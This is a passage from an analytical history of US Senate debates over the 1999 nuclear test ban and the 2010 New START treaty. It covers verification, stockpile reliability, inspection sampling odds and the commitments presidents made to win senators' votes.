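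The treaty would have improved monitoring, as its supporters said, but that did not answer the opponents' complaint that the United States would obey a complete ban while others cheated below the threshold. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, had warned that this would put the country at "an intolerable disadvantage". Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, doubted that anyone could be sure small tests would remain insignificant as technology advanced. He noted that the United States had won the Cold War partly by extending its technological lead rather than freezing it.

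The disadvantage already existed, however, because the United States had not tested since 1992, and Kohl pointed out that no major presidential candidate proposed to start again. Consenting to the treaty would have changed little at first but would have made it much harder for a later president to resume testing. Opponents feared that the condition of American weapons would make new tests necessary.

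### The American arsenal without tests

Six former defence secretaries wrote to Lott before the debate. James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird had all served under Republican presidents. They said one "dominant, inescapable result" of approving the treaty would be declining confidence in American nuclear weapons over the following decades. They recalled that the Navy had not properly tested its torpedoes before the Second World War and had needed nearly two years of fighting to fix them.

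Kyl gave technical reasons for rejecting the treaty. A nuclear weapon has thousands of parts, and its radioactive materials decay and damage the parts around them. Designers had expected weapons to last about 20 years before being replaced. Of the designs introduced since 1958, about a third had needed tests to correct problems found after deployment, and in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. If these figures are right, about a quarter of the designs had faults that would have gone unnoticed without tests ($\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$). Kyl and Lugar also complained that only one of the nine types of warhead had every modern safety feature, and that adding the rest could require tests.

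The administration planned to replace testing with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combined computer simulation, laboratory experiments and regular inspection of the weapons. The program was not due to be fully ready until 2010, so senators would have to ban tests permanently before they knew whether the substitute worked.

Joseph Biden, who led the treaty's supporters, thought it absurd that an enemy would risk attacking because some American warheads might fail. The United States had about 6,000 warheads, and he noted that 3,000 would remain if half failed. His argument was sound for scattered failures, but Lugar cited a Congressional Research Service finding that a fault in one design could affect every warhead of that type, and the arsenal would soon have only nine types, compared with 30 in 1985.

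Both sides quoted the directors of the three weapons laboratories. All three supported the treaty and said they were "confident" that the stewardship program could maintain the deterrent without tests. But James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who had opposed START II, quoted Robinson's testimony that giving up testing meant having "to live with uncertainty". The statements are compatible, because the directors expected to know less about their weapons without tests but thought they would still know enough. Clinton's six safeguards included a promise to consider withdrawing from the treaty if the government could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. Spring and Kissinger doubted that any president would find it easy to withdraw.

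### Twelve days from agreement to vote

Democrats had been demanding action on the treaty for two years. Jesse Helms, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had not held hearings on it. On 30 September Lott offered a vote on 7 October, and the Democrats refused. The next day they accepted an agreement for 14 hours of general debate, with a vote the following week. Any senator could have blocked the agreement, but none did, although the Democrats were far short of 67 votes. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said Lott had left them a choice between accepting the agreement and blocking debate on a treaty they had been asking the Senate to consider.

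The two parties measured the Senate's work on the treaty differently. Daschle counted 23 days of hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee on the INF Treaty, 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention and one on the test ban, according to the Congressional Record. Helms counted seven hearings across three committees, and more hours of scheduled floor debate than for any other recent arms control treaty. By either count, the Senate had far less time to question experts before the debate than it had for the INF Treaty in 1988. Lugar, who planned to vote no anyway, complained that the Senate was taking up the test ban in an "abrupt and truncated" manner.

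Dannheisser's *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* reports that by 8 October Clinton had admitted he did not have the votes and had joined senators of both parties who wanted a delay. John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, opposed the treaty but did not want the Senate to reject it outright, because of the message that would send abroad. He and Daniel Patrick Moynihan circulated a letter asking for postponement, and more than half the Senate signed it. On 12 October Clinton asked in writing for a delay. Daschle promised not to seek a vote before the next Congress began in 2001, unless he and Lott agreed that extraordinary circumstances required one.

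Some Republicans would not accept this exception. The commentary in the Congressional Record that had welcomed Lugar's opposition warned that Clinton might use the delay to campaign against Republican senators. Helms and Inhofe argued that under international law, a country that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. They thought postponing the vote would leave the United States bound by the test ban, and that the Senate could free it by voting the treaty down. Daschle replied that only the president could declare that the United States would not join.

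On 13 October Lott moved to bring the Senate back to the treaty, which it had set aside for an agricultural spending bill. If the motion had failed, the treaty would have stayed on the calendar without a vote. The motion passed by 55 votes to 45, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Warner voted for it despite his letter. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who supported the treaty and had hoped to defer the vote, also voted for the motion. In the final vote that evening, Specter and three other Republicans voted for the treaty, and Robert Byrd answered "present". Clinton called the result partisan politics "of the worst kind" (*The President's News Conference*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999).

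### Which objection weighed more

The condition of the American arsenal probably mattered more in the treaty's defeat than verification did. The six former defence secretaries put the arsenal first, as did Kyl and Lugar. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's statement of 5 October, reprinted by International Information Programs, was mostly about the arsenal and did not mention detecting foreign tests. Helms gave the two objections roughly equal weight, and Kissinger discussed verification before the stockpile.

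The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention despite poor monitoring, when the United States was already giving up the weapons it banned. Nuclear tests were, if anything, easier to monitor, but the test ban would have made the United States give up testing, which many senators thought it needed. The former defence secretaries would have objected to the treaty even if every foreign test could have been detected. Lugar might have accepted poor monitoring, as he had with chemical weapons, if the arsenal had been certain to last without tests, although he also thought the test ban's inspection and enforcement rules were worse than the convention's.

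The objections also reinforced each other, because a senator who doubted the American weapons would be more alarmed by secret Russian tests if the United States had given up its own. Suro's article strengthened the opposition, but Democrats were already well short of 67 votes when it appeared. Distrust of Clinton and the party-line vote on 13 October suggest that neither technical question fully explains the result.

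### What the National Academies found

In April 2000 General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who supported the treaty, commissioned a study of the technical questions raised in the debate. The panel included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel concluded in 2002 that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests if it kept skilled scientists and monitored the weapons closely. It also found that the ability to detect tests that nobody tried to hide was "significantly better than has commonly been believed". For hidden tests, the panel thought the important questions were whether a way of hiding one was practical, given the number of ways to detect a test, and whether the test would help anyone develop weapons.

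Ten years later, a second panel updated this work in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). It found that the international system had a 90 percent chance of detecting an unmuffled test well below one kiloton anywhere in the world. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, even a test perfectly muffled in a cavity would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent. The panel thought that only two ways of hiding a test, besides keeping it below the detection level, deserved serious discussion. A tester could muffle it in a cavity or disguise it as a mining explosion.

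A 10 percent risk of detection may not deter a government that wants only one test. If it needs ten, and the risks are independent, it has only about a 35 percent chance of avoiding detection every time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Tests in the same cavity would not be fully independent, so repetition may add less risk than this suggests. But the calculation leaves out American satellites and other national technical means, which the panel considered better than the international system.

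These findings answered much of Kyl's argument about muffled tests of a kiloton or more. The problem the CIA reported in 1999 remained, because detecting a small event is easier than proving it was nuclear. The system also could not reliably detect a hydronuclear experiment that released the energy of a few pounds of explosive, so the disagreement over whether tests that small matter continued.

The 2012 panel thought that tests too small to detect mattered little to the United States. Such tests might help a country develop simpler weapons for local wars, but the United States already had, or could produce, weapons at least as capable, so it could respond without testing. The panel allowed that this might change if an adversary's work required the United States to develop a type of weapon it had never tested, but the United States could then withdraw from the treaty.

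The panel also found that the United States was maintaining its arsenal without tests more successfully than the 2002 report had expected, which weakens what was probably the most influential objection in 1999. But Russia and China had modernised their own arsenals without any known tests, so the halt in testing had limited other countries' weapons less than the treaty's supporters had hoped. Most of the international seismic stations were operating by 2012 even though the treaty had not taken effect, so the United States had gained, without ratifying, much of the extra monitoring data that Berger and Cohen had promised. However, it could not request inspections until all 44 countries that the treaty lists as having nuclear reactors had ratified it.

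## New START's inspections and warhead count, 2010

In 2010, eleven years after rejecting the test ban, the Senate debated whether to send American inspectors back to Russian missile bases. Inspections had ended when START I expired on 5 December 2009. President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2010). Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

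The verification dispute was mostly about the limit of 1,550 warheads, which satellites cannot count. Christopher Bond of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, studied the intelligence agencies' classified estimate and concluded that the United States could not reliably verify this limit. Dianne Feinstein of California, the committee's Democratic chairman, studied the same estimate and told the Senate that the monitoring was adequate.

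### From a number for each type to a number for each missile

START I avoided the problem with a counting rule based on missile type, like SALT II's. It attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type, based largely on how many the missile had released in flight tests, and counted every missile of that type as carrying that number. American analysts used satellites to count the missiles, then multiplied by the attributed number. If Russia deployed 50 missiles of a type with ten attributed warheads, they counted as 500 warheads even if each carried only four. Inspectors could examine ten missiles a year, but only to confirm that none carried more than its attributed number.

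Under New START, the same 50 missiles would count as 200 warheads, because the treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. This made the total more accurate, but Russia had to tell the United States how many warheads were on its missiles, and inspectors had to check some of them.

Feinstein (2010), in *New START Treaty*, a speech to the Senate, explained how American inspectors would check Russia's warhead counts. Once the inspectors name a base, Russia may not move missiles, launchers or bombers away from it. When they arrive, Russian officials tell them how many missiles the base has and how many warheads each one carries. The inspectors then choose a missile and count its warheads. Because the Russians do not know which missile the inspectors will choose, the inspection could reveal a false figure for any of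 them.

The United States had its own reason to prefer the new rule. It planned to keep roughly 420 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 Trident missiles on submarines, and 60 bombers, according to The Washington Times (2010). That left about 1,070 warheads for the Tridents, or four to five each. Counting eight warheads for every Trident would have put the submarines alone at 1,920, well over the limit. Critics who wanted START I's rule back would have had to accept either a higher limit for both countries or much deeper cuts in American missiles, and Bond was already complaining that the treaty forced cuts on the United States but not on Russia.

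### What the negotiators kept and dropped

The new rule affected most of the other monitoring arrangements. Woolf compared the two treaties in an updated version of her report for Congress, and senators supplied further figures during the debate:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspections | 28 under the main quotas | 18 |
| Sites open to inspection | About 70, in four countries | 35, all in Russia |
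| Missiles examined for warheads | 10 a year | Up to 10 a year |
| Flight-test telemetry | Unencrypted, with recordings of nearly every test | Exchanged for up to five tests a year |
| Factory monitoring | Permanent, at Votkinsk | None, but 48 hours' notice when a missile leaves a plant |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile missiles only | All treaty-limited missiles and bombers |
| Spare mobile missiles | No more than 250 | No limit |

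Monitoring START I and SALT II had required telemetry to measure payload and to find out how many warheads a missile could release. New START limited neither, so Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify compliance. Russia had resisted sharing it, on the grounds that it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones. Feinstein said a broad exchange also carried a risk for the United States, because it might have obliged the Pentagon to hand over data on missile defence interceptors.

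Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, thought the negotiators had given up too much, and predicted that Russia would choose its older missiles for the five exchanges. He was probably right that the United States would learn less about new Russian weapons. But his complaint was mainly about intelligence, which Woolf distinguishes from verification. Some information that helps the Pentagon plan is not needed to judge whether Russia has kept to a treaty.

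The end of monitoring at the Votkinsk gate was a more direct loss to verification, since American inspectors could no longer count new mobile missiles as they left the factory. Bryan Smith, who worked on the Intelligence Committee's staff in 2010, blames the Obama administration. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) notes that monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna had cost only $12.4 million a year, by a 1991 estimate. Feinstein said that the Bush administration had dropped the Votkinsk post from the negotiations before it left office. The post mattered less than it had in 1988, because Russia was adding six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with the dozens the Soviet Union had built each year in the 1980s.

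Unique identifiers were meant to make up some of the difference. Both governments kept the serial number and location of each missile and bomber in a shared database, and inspectors could compare it with the numbers they read at a base. If Russia brought a hidden missile to a declared base, an inspector might find a number that was not in the database. Russia could copy a legitimate number onto the hidden missile, but inspectors might then come across both missiles with that number. The system could not detect a missile that never came to a declared base. Critics also noted that Russia itself supplied the numbers, and that it no longer had to announce when mobile missiles left their bases for exercises or let inspectors check them when they came back.

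### What ten inspections a year could find

Bond (2010) said in his 18 November speech, *New START Treaty*, that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force, which implies a force of between 330 and 500 missiles and bombers. A small sample can still detect cheating, but the odds depend on how much cheating there is.

Suppose that Russia has 400 missiles and puts undeclared warheads on a share $s$ of them. If inspectors examine $n$ missiles chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one with extra warheads is

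$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

With 5 percent of the missiles overloaded, the chance is about 40 percent after one year ($1-0.95^{10}$) and 79 percent after three ($1-0.95^{30}$). The next table shows how this changes with the scale of the cheating, if each overloaded missile carries five extra warheads:

| Share of missiles overloaded | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
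| 1 percent | 20 | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 | 40 percent | 79 percent |
| 25 percent | 500 | 94 percent | Over 99 percent |

A hundred extra warheads would have put Russia about 6 percent over its limit. For START II, William Perry had defined a militarily significant violation as many hundreds of extra warheads. Inspectors would very probably have found a violation that large within a year, but they could easily have missed a small one. This is an argument for the treaty if only large violations matter, but a weaker one for a senator who, like James Baker in 1992, also wants to catch patterns of marginal violations.

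The calculation's assumptions favor the inspectors. It assumes that they spend all ten visits on missiles, although they could also use them at bomber bases. It also assumes that every missile is equally likely to be chosen and that the inspectors can count the warheads accurately. The most doubtful assumption is that the extra warheads stay in place until the inspectors arrive, since Russia would have at least 24 hours' notice. If Russia could remove the extra warheads from half of the overloaded missiles at a base in that time, the chance of discovery would fall from 40 to 22 percent in the first year and from 79 to 53 percent over three years.

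Kirk made a different objection, that at 18 inspections a year it would take more than 40 years to inspect Russia's 800 launchers. That is true, but inspections can deter cheating without covering every launcher, because Russia could not know which missile would be inspected next.

Bond and Smith also doubted that inspectors could infer anything about Russia's total from what they found. Bond gave the example of an inspector finding more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared. He correctly argued that this would be suspicious but would not prove that Russia had more than 1,550, because its declared total might be far enough below that limit to leave room for the extra ones, and Russia could always offer an excuse. A false declaration would still be a breach, though, and enough of them would be hard to explain as mistakes.

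Smith went too far in adding that inspectors could not conclude that Russia was complying even if every missile they examined matched its declaration. If 10 percent of the missiles were overloaded, 30 random inspections would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{30}$). Thirty inspections that found no overloaded missiles would be good evidence against cheating on that scale, provided Russia could not tamper with the sample.

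Russia's record made tampering a reasonable worry. Under START I, Russia had obstructed American inspections of the warheads on certain missiles, and the dispute was unresolved when the treaty expired. Bond argued that this had done little harm at the time because verification relied mainly on the counting rule and satellites. New START made inspections much more important without allowing more of them. John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, answered that the intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia never exceeded START I's limits, and that the two countries had settled many disputes by talking.

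### Legal preparations to break out

Bond worried more that Russia could prepare to exceed the limit without violating the treaty. It could declare one warhead on a missile, test the same type with six, and keep the other five in storage nearby. START I would have counted six warheads for every such missile. New START also set no limit on spare missiles, so Russia could legally store those too. If Russia did this with 100 missiles, it could add 500 warheads, roughly the number that worried senators about the SS-19s under START II.

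In the timing condition $T_d + T_r < T_a$, $T_a$ would shrink to the time it takes to load the warheads, because Russia would have done the slow part in advance. On the day before a breakout, inspectors could find every missile carrying exactly what Russia had declared.

Smith drafted the committee Republicans' classified report, which Bond sent to other senators. According to Smith, breakout was probably the agencies' top monitoring concern, and they thought Russia was unlikely to cheat on the warhead limit because it had a more attractive legal option. He says his report was consistent with the facts in the National Intelligence Estimate. Smith is a partisan source describing a document that the public cannot read, but his account would explain why Bond's speech moved quickly from sampling to breakout.

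The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* replied that breakout was a bigger worry for Russia than for the United States. The United States would meet the limit partly by taking warheads off submarine missiles, so it would have many empty places to put them back. Russia, with fewer missiles, would be closer to its maximum load. Even Smith cites an estimate that Russia could put about a third more warheads on its missiles and that the United States could add more. The United States could therefore respond quickly to a breakout and would gain little from more warning. This does not refute Bond, who also worried about the instability of a crisis in which both sides hurry to reload.

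Feinstein thought a secret breakout was implausible. Russia's forces were already at or near the limits and had been shrinking for a decade. If Moscow wanted more warheads, it could withdraw from the treaty, as the United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty, and avoid the risk of being caught.

### The year without inspectors

New START's supporters asked senators to compare it with having no treaty, since START I had expired. The United States and Russia had promised to respect START I's spirit but had not agreed to continue inspections, according to The Washington Times. On 16 December 2010, Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, told the Senate that American inspectors had last been in Russia 376 days earlier.

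Richard Lugar, who had voted against the test ban partly because of its inspection rules, led the Republicans who supported New START. In the Congressional Record (2010), he reminded the Senate that uncertainty about Soviet weapons had been expensive during the Cold War, because the United States had built more weapons out of caution. Without inspections, he said, intelligence agencies would need to move satellites from the search for terrorists to watching Russia. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, warned that planners would then have to rely on "worst-case analyses".

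James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said of the treaty, "We're better off with it." Bond conceded that this was generally true. But he thought that the gain might be insignificant or modest in some important respects, which he could describe only in his classified letter, and that a simple agreement to exchange information could have achieved it without any American cuts. Supporters could reasonably reply that the two countries had already failed to agree on a stopgap for inspections alone, and that Russia would have no obvious reason to offer one if the Senate rejected the treaty.

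Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the new inspection system was in some ways better than the old one. In a letter to Kerry, Gates wrote that he, Mullen and the head of Strategic Command judged that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout", because of the treaty's verification system and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and adapt. The second reason would hold even if the inspections found nothing. The State Department said that Russian cheating would have "little if any effect" on the American ability to retaliate, since submarines and bombers would still get through.

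This alarmed senators who might have accepted a more modest claim. Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of cheating mattered. John McCain, the Arizona Republican, told Chilton at a hearing in July that if cheating had little effect, "we've been wasting a lot of time and money on negotiations". Chilton then said that cheating would have some effect but that the United States would detect significant cheating. The administration could have avoided the trouble by saying that the deterrent would survive cheating, which was very likely true, without suggesting that cheating was unimportant. A breakout could frighten allies and damage relations with Moscow even if American submarines were safe.

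### How both sides used the same estimate

The intelligence agencies finished their estimate in June 2010, and the Intelligence Committee received it on 30 June. The committee questioned senior intelligence officials at a hearing in July and then sent them more than 70 written questions. Feinstein said that none of the officials had challenged the estimate's judgments. Bond did not claim otherwise, and neither senator accused the other of misquoting the estimate.

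Bond, Feinstein, Gates and Clapper could disagree about the same estimate because they were asking different questions. Bond asked whether the agencies could confirm, with the treaty's tools, that Russia had no more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Feinstein asked whether they could carry out their monitoring duties under the treaty as a whole, which included counting launchers, tracking missiles by serial number and watching bases. Gates asked whether Russia could cheat enough to gain a military advantage, and Clapper asked whether the agencies would know more with the treaty than without it. An estimate with low confidence on the warhead limit and higher confidence on launchers would be consistent with all four answers. The estimate is still classified, so the public cannot tell what confidence levels it contained.

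Feinstein told the Senate that the agencies could "effectively monitor" Russian activities, while Bond said that the United States could not "reliably verify" one number. Only Bond's claim was about verification, a judgment that the Intelligence Committee had left to individual senators in 1979.

James Baker testified that New START's verification did not appear "as rigorous or extensive" as START I's, and opponents of the treaty quoted him repeatedly. Lugar, however, listed him among its endorsers. Baker evidently thought that weaker verification was still good enough for this treaty.

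Supporters also noted that the Senate had voted 95 to 0 to approve the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads without any verification measures. Bond answered that START I's inspections were still running at the time and that the United States had planned to make the treaty's cuts anyway. His second point was stronger. Woolf explains that START I's inspections could not have verified the Moscow Treaty, because the two governments had never agreed on which warheads to count.

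### Inhofe's amendment to triple the inspections

James Inhofe, who had opposed START II and the test ban, proposed tripling inspections from 18 to 54 a year. He wanted to raise inspections of bases with deployed weapons from 10 to 30, and those of other sites from 8 to 24 (Congressional Record, *Amendment No. 4833*, 2010).

Inhofe argued that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. A hundred hidden warheads would be less than 2 percent of START I's limit of 6,000 but more than 6 percent of New START's limit of 1,550. Harold Brown had made the same point to the Senate in 1991. Inhofe also objected that inspectors would have to give 24 hours' notice instead of nine, and that they would examine debris instead of watching Russia destroy its missiles. He feared Russia could show them the same debris more than once.

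His comparison of inspection numbers was misleading. He said that START I had allowed 600 inspections over 15 years, or 40 a year, against 18 under New START. The usual figure for START I is 28 a year, and the difference probably comes from the many inspections outside the yearly quotas, such as those that checked the first exchange of data. Kerry noted that there were half as many sites to inspect. He also said that each visit to a base with deployed weapons would combine a warhead count with a check of the base's inventory, which had required two inspections under START I. Counted that way, New START's 10 double inspections and 8 others would equal START I's 28. But combining the two did not let inspectors count the warheads on more missiles, which was what the new treaty most needed them to do.

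Tripling the inspections to thirty missiles a year would have given inspectors a 79 percent chance of finding a violation on 5 percent of missiles in one year instead of three. It would not have changed the notice period or prevented Russia from legally storing spare warheads.

Kerry warned that Russia would demand the same rights. The United States had eight bases with deployed weapons, so each could have had nearly four Russian visits a year. Each visit would stop all movement of missiles or bombers from a day before the inspectors arrived until they left. Inhofe was willing to accept this because, he said, "They cheat and we don't." The more serious problem was that his amendment changed the treaty's text, so Russia would have had to agree to it, and the United States would have had no inspections during the negotiations. For someone worried about Russian cheating, it made little sense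 to risk 18 inspections a year in the hope of getting 54, unless he thought the treaty was bad for other reasons.

The amendment failed. The Senate had already rejected two other changes to the treaty's text. Michael Enzi, a Wyoming Republican who voted against the treaty, complained afterwards that the Senate had accepted only two amendments, on modernising the nuclear weapons complex and on missile defence. Both amended the resolution of ratification, and neither dealt with verification.

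### The monitoring conditions and the final vote

The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the resolution by 14 votes to 4 in September, and it already contained several provisions on monitoring. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) prints the final text:

- Before the treaty took effect, and every year afterwards, the president had to certify that American satellites and other national technical means, together with the treaty's inspections, were sufficient for effective monitoring and for timely warning of a Russian breakout. After the first year he also had to report how the government would use them.
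- If he determined that Russia intended to break out of the limits, he had to tell the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees immediately, so that they could consider whether the United States should withdraw.
- If Russia violated the treaty in a way that threatened American security, he had to consult the Senate, seek an urgent meeting at the highest level, and report on how the United States would respond.
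- Each January he had to certify that Russia was complying or explain in detail how it was not, and say how much telemetry either side had encrypted.

A separate declaration, which did not bind the president, asked for briefings on compliance at least four times a year.

The certificate repeated an idea that Lugar had pressed on START II, but it was due every year instead of once. It also resembled the high-confidence condition that the Senate had struck from its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it set a different standard. A president could honestly say that satellites and inspections together were "sufficient" without claiming high confidence in the warhead count. Smith thinks that people who have read the estimate may be surprised that presidents signed the certificate. Its value to the Senate lay mostly in the annual reports, which would make it harder for an administration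 to let monitoring decline unnoticed.

On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65, so it would have failed if seven supporters had voted no. All the Democrats, both independents and 13 Republicans voted for it, and 26 Republicans voted against. Bond was absent. Inhofe, McCain and Kirk voted no, as did Jon Kyl, who had travelled to Geneva with Feinstein during the negotiations and was bargaining with the administration over money for the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants.

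Kyl had led the attack on verification in 1999, and in November 2009 he had warned that the end of START I would cost the United States "a significant source of information" about Russian forces. Yet when he set out his concerns on the Senate floor on 16 December 2010, he spoke at length about modernising American weapons and missile defence, and said his vote would depend partly on missile defence.

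Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said that day that verification was probably the major issue for him. According to the Congressional Record, he had read the estimate once and planned to reread it over the weekend, hoping to satisfy himself about the classified parts. He voted no, while Johnny Isakson, also a Georgia Republican, voted yes. Isakson said in the Congressional Record that the two contentious points in committee had been missile defence and modernisation, and that Kerry and Lugar had settled both.

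## What senators received in return for consent, 1963-2010

Kerry and Lugar could satisfy Isakson partly because President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear warheads and the laboratories and plants that maintain them. Presidents had been making such promises to the Senate since 1963. A few of these promises made cheating easier to detect or respond to, but most served other purposes.

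| Agreement | Who asked | Promises that dealt with cheating | Other promises | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Joint Chiefs, Senate leaders | Better detection, readiness to resume banned tests | Underground tests, laboratories | Letter |
| SALT I, 1972 | Melvin Laird, Henry Jackson | None | New weapons, equal limits in the next treaty | Testimony, amendment to a joint resolution |
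| SALT II, 1979 | Robert Byrd, Sam Nunn, John Glenn | Replacement of the Iranian listening posts | New missiles, higher defence spending | Letter, testimony, budget plan |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | David Boren | More intelligence collection | None | Spending commitment |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Clinton offered | Monitoring, intelligence, readiness to test | Warhead maintenance, laboratories, possible withdrawal | Presidential statement |
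| New START, 2010 | Jon Kyl, Bob Corker, Lamar Alexander | Yearly certificate on monitoring | Warheads, plants, missile defence | Budget plan, letters, conditions |

### Kennedy's letter

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests.

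In September 1963 Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, suggested that President Kennedy put his policy in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points. Four matched the Joint Chiefs' safeguards. The others concerned the president's freedom to use nuclear weapons in war, Soviet forces in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Kennedy said his officials had already told Senate committees all of this, so he conceded little by repeating it.

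Two weeks later the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty would have failed if fifteen supporters had switched, and nobody can say how many senators the letter persuaded. The Joint Chiefs' support, given in return for the safeguards, probably mattered more.

Two of the safeguards dealt directly with cheating. Better detection would reveal a Soviet test sooner, and readiness to resume testing would let the United States respond faster. But the promise of underground tests had the largest effect. The United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests underground after 1963, so senators who cared about weapons development gave up little by voting for the treaty.

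### Weapons promised with the SALT agreements

In 1972 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told senators that the United States would still have an adequate deterrent after five years of SALT I, provided that Congress approved the weapons the president wanted, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and Site Defense, a system to protect missile silos. Of the three, only Trident was still going ahead when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. Carter had cancelled the B-1. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) cited this history to argue against SALT II. A president who promises weapons outside a treaty depends on Congress to pay for them and on his successors to keep building them.

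Henry Jackson's request on the Interim Agreement cost no money. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. Because it was not a treaty, Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. Jackson attached an amendment urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment could not bind the Soviet Union, but SALT II set the same launcher ceilings for both countries. Jackson opposed SALT II anyway, saying it was unequal.

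In October 1979 Carter gave Robert Byrd written assurances about new cruise missiles and the MX, a large new land-based missile. According to Guidry, people had long expected Byrd's support, so the letter probably did not change his vote, but it gave the treaty's supporters an active ally who controlled the Senate's calendar. Carter also moved towards Sam Nunn's demand for more defence spending, announcing a plan in December for increases of more than 4 percent a year after inflation. The invasion of Afghanistan ended the debate before anyone could tell whether this had won Nunn's vote.

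The MX outlasted the treaty it had been used to promote. The Air Force renamed the missile the Peacekeeper and put 50 in silos in Wyoming. The missiles were gone by 2012, when the Pentagon was preparing to eliminate or convert the empty silos.

### Boren's satellites and Clinton's safeguards

David Boren's 1988 request for satellites and other intelligence collection was unusual because it was entirely about verification. He had little need to threaten the INF Treaty, which passed easily, and his demand may not have changed any votes. He was looking ahead to later treaties. Such a bargain was weak because intelligence budgets were secret, so the public could not check whether the money arrived. Commitments to monitoring could also fade, as Lugar complained in the START II debate.

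Clinton offered six safeguards for the test ban without waiting for senators to ask. Four updated the promises of 1963: modern laboratories, readiness to resume testing, research on monitoring, and better intelligence on foreign weapons programmes. The other two, the Stockpile Stewardship Program and the promise to consider withdrawing from the treaty, were new.

The safeguards do not seem to have changed many votes, since only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Kennedy had been able to promise underground tests to senators who wanted tests. Clinton was asking the Senate to ban those tests, and could offer only a substitute for testing that would not be ready for another decade.

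There was a separate reason to doubt the promise to consider withdrawal. Spring recalled that American negotiators had said in 1972 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty if its forces became vulnerable. He thought they had become vulnerable by the early 1980s, yet the United States stayed in. It did withdraw in 2002, three years after he wrote, but President George W. Bush made that decision because he wanted missile defences, so the episode mainly shows that a president may leave a treaty he already dislikes.

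### The plan that Section 1251 required

New START produced the most detailed bargain of the series, and it is unusually well documented. Before the treaty was signed, Congress passed Section 1251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010, which required the president to report how he would maintain American nuclear forces and how much he would spend. In May 2010 the Obama administration sent the Senate a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on the warhead programmes of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and plants. The plan included another $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers.

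Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, thought that most of the $80 billion was not new. In *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, a memo to their Republican colleagues, Kyl and Corker (2010) calculated that about $70 billion would only keep the existing complex running. They compared the person in charge of the arsenal to a mechanic in a leaky garage from 1942 who must guarantee, without ever turning the key, that eight Ferraris will start after decades in storage.

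In August Kyl denied that he was setting a price for his vote. He then told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra money. The administration delivered some of it before the vote. In late September Congress passed a stopgap bill that kept almost every government programme at the previous year's level but gave the NNSA its requested increase of $624 million a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the memo.

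The larger concession came in November. Kyl told the Senate in 2012 that General Kevin Chilton and a senior Pentagon official had flown to Phoenix during a recess and admitted that he was right and the plan was more than $4 billion short over five years. On 17 November the administration added $4.1 billion to the five-year budget and raised the ten-year total to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion.

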